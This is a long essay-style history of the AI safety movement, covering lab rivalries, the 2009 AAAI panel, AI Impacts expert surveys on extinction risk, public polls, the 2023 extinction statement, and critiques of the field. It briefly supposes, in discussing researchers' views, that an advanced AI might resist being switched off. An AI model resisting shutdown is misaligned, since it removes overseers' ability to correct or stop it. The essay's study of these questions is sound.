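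Fear of AI helped to create both OpenAI and Anthropic, and competition between them then made OpenAI less careful. According to the Less Wrong *Book review*, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022, when OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT after hearing a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Hassabis told Mallaby that OpenAI had parked its tanks on DeepMind's lawn, and Mallaby concluded that the incentives to move gradually had collapsed.

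Some critics go further and argue that Anthropic's founders did the most to speed up AI while they were still at OpenAI. Drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, they say that Amodei and his colleagues led the work of rapidly scaling up the GPT models and published research showing that performance improves predictably with size. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the critics' factual claims about the company were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on it. Even if the critics are right about who led the work, their conclusion depends on how soon someone else would have done it.

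### Would it have happened anyway?

The technical advances behind today's AI systems owed little to the outreach. AlexNet came from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto in 2012, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design language models now depend on, in 2017. Hinton told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people, but that he carried on with his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Large companies also saw AI's potential early. Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis refused because Mark Zuckerberg seemed as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing as about AI.

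Companies do not always exploit a discovery as soon as it appears. Sutskever read the transformer paper the day it went online and told Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, to drop everything and build a language model with it. He told Mallaby that he had been thinking about the underlying problem since his doctorate. DeepMind underestimated how much could be gained by making models bigger, and fell behind for a while. Google had invented the transformer and had far more computing power, so it would probably have built such models eventually, but OpenAI seems to have made this happen sooner.

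The outreach probably shifted the timing of AI development by years rather than decades, though nobody has found a good way to estimate the effect. More computing power and better algorithms would have attracted investment even without Yudkowsky's essays. The main uncertainty is about the early 2010s, when so few people were trying to build AGI that one investor or company could make a noticeable difference.

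Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The Less Wrong reviewer was not convinced, because the rivalry between Musk, Altman and Hassabis began for reasons unrelated to China or any other outside pressure. This is a fair objection to the idea that these particular people had to compete, but it does not show that a single project could have lasted. Google, Facebook and others had the money to compete with such a project, and would have had a strong reason to once the technology was obviously profitable.

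### Safety teams and broken promises

If companies would have built advanced AI anyway, the outreach may have done good by making some of them more careful. Mallaby found that every early AI laboratory began with people saying that they must not destroy humanity. In 2014, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* (9to5Google) reported that Hassabis was planning oversight of the technology Google had just bought. Legg went on to lead DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety. Fortune (2017) reported that the company was testing whether learning programs behaved safely in simple grid-based games.

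LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook (now Meta) for years, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at zero, a figure that Mallaby called crazy. If all the leading AI companies had employed chief scientists with this view, they might have had much smaller safety teams. Some defenders of the companies similarly argue that if everyone who worries about existential risk refuses to work there, progress will slow only slightly, and the people who remain will care less about safety.

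Joshua Achiam (2023), an OpenAI employee who had firmly opposed commercialising the company's work in 2019, later judged Altman "far from perfect" on safety but much better than most alternatives. Achiam disclosed a financial interest in the company. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), Thiel, a critic of the safety movement, warned Altman in 2023 that Yudkowsky had "programmed" half of OpenAI's staff to believe in the danger. Thiel was exaggerating, but his complaint suggests that the warnings had reached many of the people building the technology.

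Commercial pressure has sometimes overridden the founders' early good intentions. Hassabis had wanted to limit Google's use of DeepMind's technology, including for weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who has since resigned from Google, said in 2026 that he had tried and failed to stop the company from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The founders' beliefs had the most influence while the founders controlled their companies, but they had to give up some control to pay for computing power.

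The argument for safety teams also depends on whether their research can solve the problem in time. In 2023 Legg estimated a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have worked out how to keep powerful AI systems acting as their creators intend. If he is right, having careful people in charge may have been worth speeding up AI development by a few years, but if MIRI is right that nobody is close to a solution, the lost years mattered far more than the teams.

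### What the people involved say now

MIRI says that it was central to building the field of AI alignment, but that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency". Its own history describes the Singularity Summit as a conference on subjects such as robotics and regenerative medicine, and doesn't mention the introduction to Thiel. Soares, who now leads MIRI's campaign with Yudkowsky, commented on a draft of Altman's plans for AGI in 2023. Altman had written that access to AGI should be widely shared, and Soares compared giving everyone equal access to putting "a nuclear bomb in every household".

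Thiel has turned against people he once funded. In a talk on 15 September 2025, he said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings reported by Gizmodo. He was referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and to Yudkowsky. His position has changed less than this suggests. The Less Wrong post *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* describes him as a leading proponent of the idea that technological progress has stagnated. Someone with that view could support the Institute while it hoped to build a Friendly AI and oppose it once it wanted to stop everyone from building one.

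Hassabis still hopes for some of the coordination he failed to get through a single project. In 2026 he proposed a standards body within the US government to oversee the companies developing the most advanced AI, modelled on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Tallinn still invests in AI and spends the proceeds on making it safer. He accepts that it is fair to criticise him for this, but he does not think the world would obviously be better if he had refused to invest in Anthropic.

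## What AI researchers and the public came to believe

Some founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the warning about existential risk from AI well before they started their companies. Most AI researchers had paid it little attention. When a group of them first examined it formally, in 2008 and 2009, they wanted the field to reassure the public. In 2023, two of the best-known scientists in AI signed a statement that compared the risk from AI with nuclear war.

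### A panel that recommended reassurance

In 2008 Horvitz, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American association of AI researchers, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. AAAI said that "anxieties about AI" among scientists and the public made the subject worth more thought, and asked the panel to separate myths from real possibilities. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, and Dietterich, who later received one of the Future of Life Institute's grants.

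*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the panel's findings that August. One group of panellists had looked at fears about the distant future, another at nearer problems such as privacy and malicious software, and a third at law and ethics, including who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. The first group was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. It suggested outreach to tell people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The summary did not give the reasons for this comfort, so outsiders could not check them.

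The panel was mainly responding to Kurzweil and to science fiction. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the source of the utopian view and blamed novels and films for the frightening one. They did not mention the Singularity Institute, then nine years old, or Yudkowsky's chapter for Oxford University Press. But the panellists agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted work on how likely an intelligence explosion was. The field therefore already had part of the agenda that the Future of Life Institute promoted in 2015.

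The panel did not succeed in reassuring the public, and the *New York Times* covered it under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that the panel also led to something more lasting, a long-term project of the same name on AI's effects on society.

### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The best evidence on how opinion was spread across the field comes from surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the forecasting project that received one of the 2015 grants. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They sent it to everyone they could reach who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They repeated the survey in 2022 with researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and in 2023 they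 added four more publication venues.

Respondents to the surveys estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming it would arrive at some point, they then assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They also rated how much society should prioritise research aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, compared with its current priority, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more".

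| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | about 20,000 |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| "Extremely good" outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
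| Want safety research to have a higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The surveys in this table used almost identical questions, so their answers can be compared. The earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom isn't comparable, because it used an easier test for machine intelligence and reached different groups of people. A 2019 survey of the same kind of researchers found a median estimate of only 2% for an extremely bad outcome, but its organisers had reworded many of the questions.

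Questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment are newer. In 2022, one group of respondents estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5%. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. Their median was higher, at 10%, although the second event is only one way for the first to happen. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that the difference might be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that a specific story might seem more believable than a general one. Both medians were unchanged in 2023, and a new version of the first question, limited to the next hundred years, also had a median of 5%.

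Researchers' estimates varied widely around the median of 5%. In 2022 a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, while 48% gave it at least a 10% chance. The share giving it at least 10% fell to 38% in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the two later surveys. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

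Support for the Singularity Institute's central argument grew much less than support for safety research. The argument, as described in the surveys, was that AI that does nearly all research could speed up progress more than tenfold within five years. In 2016, 51% of respondents thought this argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, and in 2022, 54% did. In every survey, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of matching them.

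Researchers were more receptive to Russell's version of the problem, in which a capable system gives people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. In 2022, 58% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, a higher rating than in 2016. But 40% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only 27% thought it more valuable. Many researchers apparently accepted that the problem was important but not that it was urgent, and MIRI most needed to convince them of the urgency.

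AI researchers' views were also far from MIRI's present policy. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 5% chose "much slower", 30% chose "somewhat slower", and 39% wanted faster progress. More than half thought people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of the research.

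Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and, about a year later, described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 figures to represent researchers' opinion, although those figures are now old for a field that changes this quickly.

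### How far to trust the numbers

About five out of six people who received the 2023 survey did not answer it, and critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts has several good replies. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and most participants received $50. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The most convincing evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of interest in the subject, and their median estimate was also 5%.

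Selection could also bias the results in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. These people might expect AI sooner without thinking it more dangerous.

The bigger weakness is that researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. These dates are about 70 years apart, although the two events are nearly the same. Estimates of extinction may be just as sensitive to wording. The phrase about "disempowerment" also covers futures in which humans survive, and Grace acknowledged that literal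 extinction might account for only a small part of the 5%.

In a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, though only about 5% of the target population took part. In a forecasting project the same year, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, was 0.38%. Superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on questions that resolve within a few years, so it isn't clear which group deserves more trust.

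AI Impacts is not a neutral observer either. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped to pay for its surveys. The paper on the first survey was the sixteenth most discussed academic paper in the world in 2017, and newspapers widely quoted the 2022 results in articles about the dangers of AI. The 5% figure became one of the movement's most effective pieces of publicity. Neither the funding nor the publicity makes the figure wrong, and the surveys' methods are stronger than those of most comparable surveys.

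### From a few institutes to a field

The number of people working on AI safety grew from almost nothing. Tallinn knew of two to five serious groups in 2011, and in 2015 about 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute for funding. Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund provided a large sum in 2022 but closed that year when FTX went bankrupt. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable AI models, according to *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in *Science*. That was roughly as much as Open Philanthropy had committed between 2015 and 2020.

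These figures cannot be combined into a single trend, because they measure different things (groups, applications and promised money) and because "AI safety" has no fixed definition. The Future of Life Institute's applicants included people who worked on weapons and unemployment. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as anything aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, and their examples included both making algorithms easier to interpret and studying existential risk. Researchers who have never worried about extinction could account for much of the growth under such a broad definition.

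In the 2023 survey, only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, an answer the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". AI Impacts reasoned that nearly everyone who works on existential risk would have chosen it. If so, at most about one in ten of these researchers worked in that field, and probably far fewer, since someone can be very interested in a subject without working on it.

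How these people came to the field is harder to establish. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical route in which a computer science student interested in ethics joins a society, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. They present this as a hypothetical case that resembles many real careers, so it cannot show what share of the field arrived that way. MIRI's records for 2013 fit the same pattern, since most of its larger donors had first discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing. But MIRI's donors are the people one would most expect to have come by that route, and a machine learning researcher who moved into safety after 2016 could easily have started from an ordinary technical paper.

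*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts had encountered few of the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Grace and colleagues likewise found that people who had thought more about the risks gave somewhat higher estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome. As with the Less Wrong surveys, these correlations do not show whether reading about the dangers persuaded anyone.

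### What the public feared

US polls in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, found that people were very concerned about AI, but mostly about everyday harms. Grace and colleagues compared several of these polls with their own results.

| Concern | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading content | 85% (YouGov); about 80% (Harvard CAPS/Harris) | 86% |
| Loss of jobs | 50% (YouGov); 68% (Harvard CAPS/Harris) | 47% |

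YouGov surveyed 1,000 people, and Harvard CAPS/Harris surveyed 2,068 registered voters. The rows are only roughly comparable, because Harris asked about "mass unemployment", while researchers were asked about automation that leaves most people economically powerless. In a Gallup poll, 75% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

People had become worried about AI, but mainly about dangers other than those the early organisations emphasised. False content worried more people than anything else in the YouGov poll, and it was also the researchers' top concern. Of the 11 dangers the researchers rated, a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh by the share who were extremely concerned. The Singularity Institute had been describing this danger since 2001.

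In the Harris poll, the third of voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who had not. Using AI may reduce concern, or concerned people may avoid using it. AI researchers, who know the technology best, were about as concerned as voters who had never used it.

These polls all came after ChatGPT, so they cannot show how much it changed opinion. Already in 2009, Horvitz and Selman described growing public concern about AI's long-term effects, and some of their panellists mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as causes. But Horvitz and Selman were reporting an impression, and they gave no figures to compare with those of 2023.

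Polls that ask the public for the probability of extinction require particular caution. In one experiment, college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then answered in the same "1 in" form. Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had simply given a percentage. Most people probably have no settled number in mind, so they form their opinion partly in response to the question.

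Survey answers depend just as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of people who attended a talk at Harvard. Before the talk, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023. People who attend an event on existential risk are not typical of the public, so the result is mainly useful as a caution to organisations that judge their progress by the views of their own audiences.

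In 2026, Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and nine out of ten models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the human experts gave. Models are trained on what people write, so this agreement is weak evidence about the risk, though it may show that a figure of around 10% has become common in writing about AI.

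### The statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named Hinton and Bengio first, followed by Altman and Hassabis. Roose (2023) reported in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including leaders of three of the top AI companies.

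Hinton and Bengio had also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, but that letter avoided the word "extinction", while the new statement was almost entirely about it. Someone who only wanted more reliable software could not comfortably sign the new statement, so its signatures are much better evidence of concern about extinction than those on the 2015 letter. They don't show that the signatories agreed about what to do. Altman and Hassabis signed while their companies were racing to build more capable systems, and the statement did not ask them to stop.

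Some critics suspected that the companies talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful and to draw attention away from present harms. Those motives could explain why an executive would sign the statement, but Hinton and Bengio had made their names as academics. Their signatures gave it the kind of support that Karnofsky had criticised the Singularity Institute for lacking.

Signing the statement may also have been a bigger change than the surveys suggest. The main change by 2023 may have been in what respected people were willing to say in public. The median researcher had been giving an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance since at least 2016, but in confidential answers. The statement was meant to make it easier to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, because doing so can be difficult, according to its preamble as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of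 extinction'* (2023).

### Persuasion or progress?

If the early organisations persuaded researchers, concern should have begun to rise before AI became impressive, and it should have risen most among people who had heard the arguments. If progress in AI persuaded them, concern should have risen after the breakthroughs and as researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. A third possibility is that researchers were privately worried all along and spoke up once prominent colleagues did. In that case, public statements would change a good deal while anonymous estimates of the risk stayed much the same.

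The most direct testimony supports the view that progress in AI changed researchers' minds. In *Intelligence Explosion*, at the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, Selman recalled that members of the panel he and Horvitz had led thought AI's effects deserved careful study but not urgent action. They found the warnings, which came from outside the field, alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, and Selman thought the main reason was that machine perception was starting to work. He was well placed to judge, and he said this at a conference whose organisers would have welcomed credit for the change.

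Selman's account doesn't rule out a contribution from the warnings. Researchers could see from better image recognition that AI was advancing, but they needed a separate argument to conclude that an advanced AI might resist being switched off. By 2015 the organisations had spent years refining that argument, and progress in AI may have made researchers willing to listen to it.

The surveys fit less well with the simple explanation that progress in AI raised concern about its risks. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved by only one year, yet support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 19 percentage points. Only 167 people answered that question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but if these were random samples, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about nine points. Between 2022 and 2023, ChatGPT appeared and the expected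 date moved 13 years closer, but support for safety research rose by only two points and the average estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

Most of the measured rise in support for safety research came before ChatGPT, when researchers as a group did not think human-level AI was getting much closer. This is some evidence that outreach persuaded researchers, since the 2015 grants and papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had made the subject familiar and respectable by then. But AI also advanced greatly between 2016 and 2022, and researchers saw more of its failures as companies put it to use. A researcher who had never heard of Yudkowsky could want more safety research because existing systems were biased or unreliable. The field also took in many newcomers, and the published figures compare whole samples, so they cannot separate researchers who changed their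 minds from newcomers who already held different views.

The first survey took place in 2016, after *Superintelligence*, the open letter and the grants, so the baseline would already include any immediate effect they had. The 5% median does not show whether the outreach changed opinions either, because people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. They might have picked up the idea indirectly from the organisations, or equally from films.

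Progress in AI is a likelier explanation for the public's concern than the organisations' outreach. In 2023, people most feared fake videos and lost jobs, which ChatGPT and similar products had made easy to imagine, while the organisations had mostly warned of existential risk. The organisations probably had more influence on the few scientists, officials and executives whose words then reached the public through the news.

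### Who built the field, and who was left out

Ahmed and colleagues focus more on how one group came to have so much say over the warnings than on whether the warnings were correct. They argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and others with related ideas have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members recruit through online forums and careers advice, write forecasts and research papers, and run prize competitions. Each activity supports the others. For example, a forecast gives people a reason to join, and those who join write more papers and forecasts. Because members also work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas continue to reach decision-makers.

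Much of this matches the history of the early organisations. The Singularity Institute recruited from a website its own staff had helped to write, the 2015 grants included several for people already in effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy paid for both research and the surveys that measured concern. But every new field has to recruit people, raise money and set up places to publish, so it should be judged by whether outsiders can correct its mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's burdens by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths.

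The community may also be less united than it looks from outside. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is an AI takeover, but McLean found more opposition to the standard views than expected. The sample is small, and people can disagree about a lot and still share the assumptions that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

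Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, made a harsher criticism in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (December 2022). She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement with an alarming influence on AI research, and wrote that it was helping to create a race to spread harmful systems. About nine in ten survey respondents from the early rationality community were indeed men. AI research in general had a similar imbalance, since only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey were women. The organisations did not create this imbalance, but they recruited among programmers and mathematicians, which did little to correct it.

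Narrow membership could affect which dangers the field studies. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic chapter on donors in this area, finds that they focus unusually heavily on technical problems and less on social ones. It also notes a tension in trying to make AI safer by working with the companies advancing it. *AI safety on whose terms?* criticises the technical agenda as inadequate, and notes that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue that regulators should pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how institutions actually use AI.

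The surveys are partial evidence against the charge of distraction. The researchers who gave extinction a 5% chance were also very worried about false information, authoritarian control and inequality, so one concern had not driven out the others. But governments have limited money and officials' time, and £100 million spent on the most capable models is not available for workers who lose their jobs.

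Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have gone further and criticised the origins of the ideas. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a group of movements concerned with transforming humanity or securing its distant future. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the pursuit of AGI has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They believe that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability.

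Some of the history supports the TESCREAL label. The Singularity Institute found its first audience on transhumanist mailing lists, and Bostrom sent his racist email to one. But Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label implies that anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist can be convinced that AI is dangerous without wanting to transform the human species. The label also groups MIRI with the companies it wants to stop. Torres's answer is that the two sides have much the same vision of the distant future and differ over how to get there. But that difference is the one that matters to anyone who has to decide whether to allow the next generation of AI systems.
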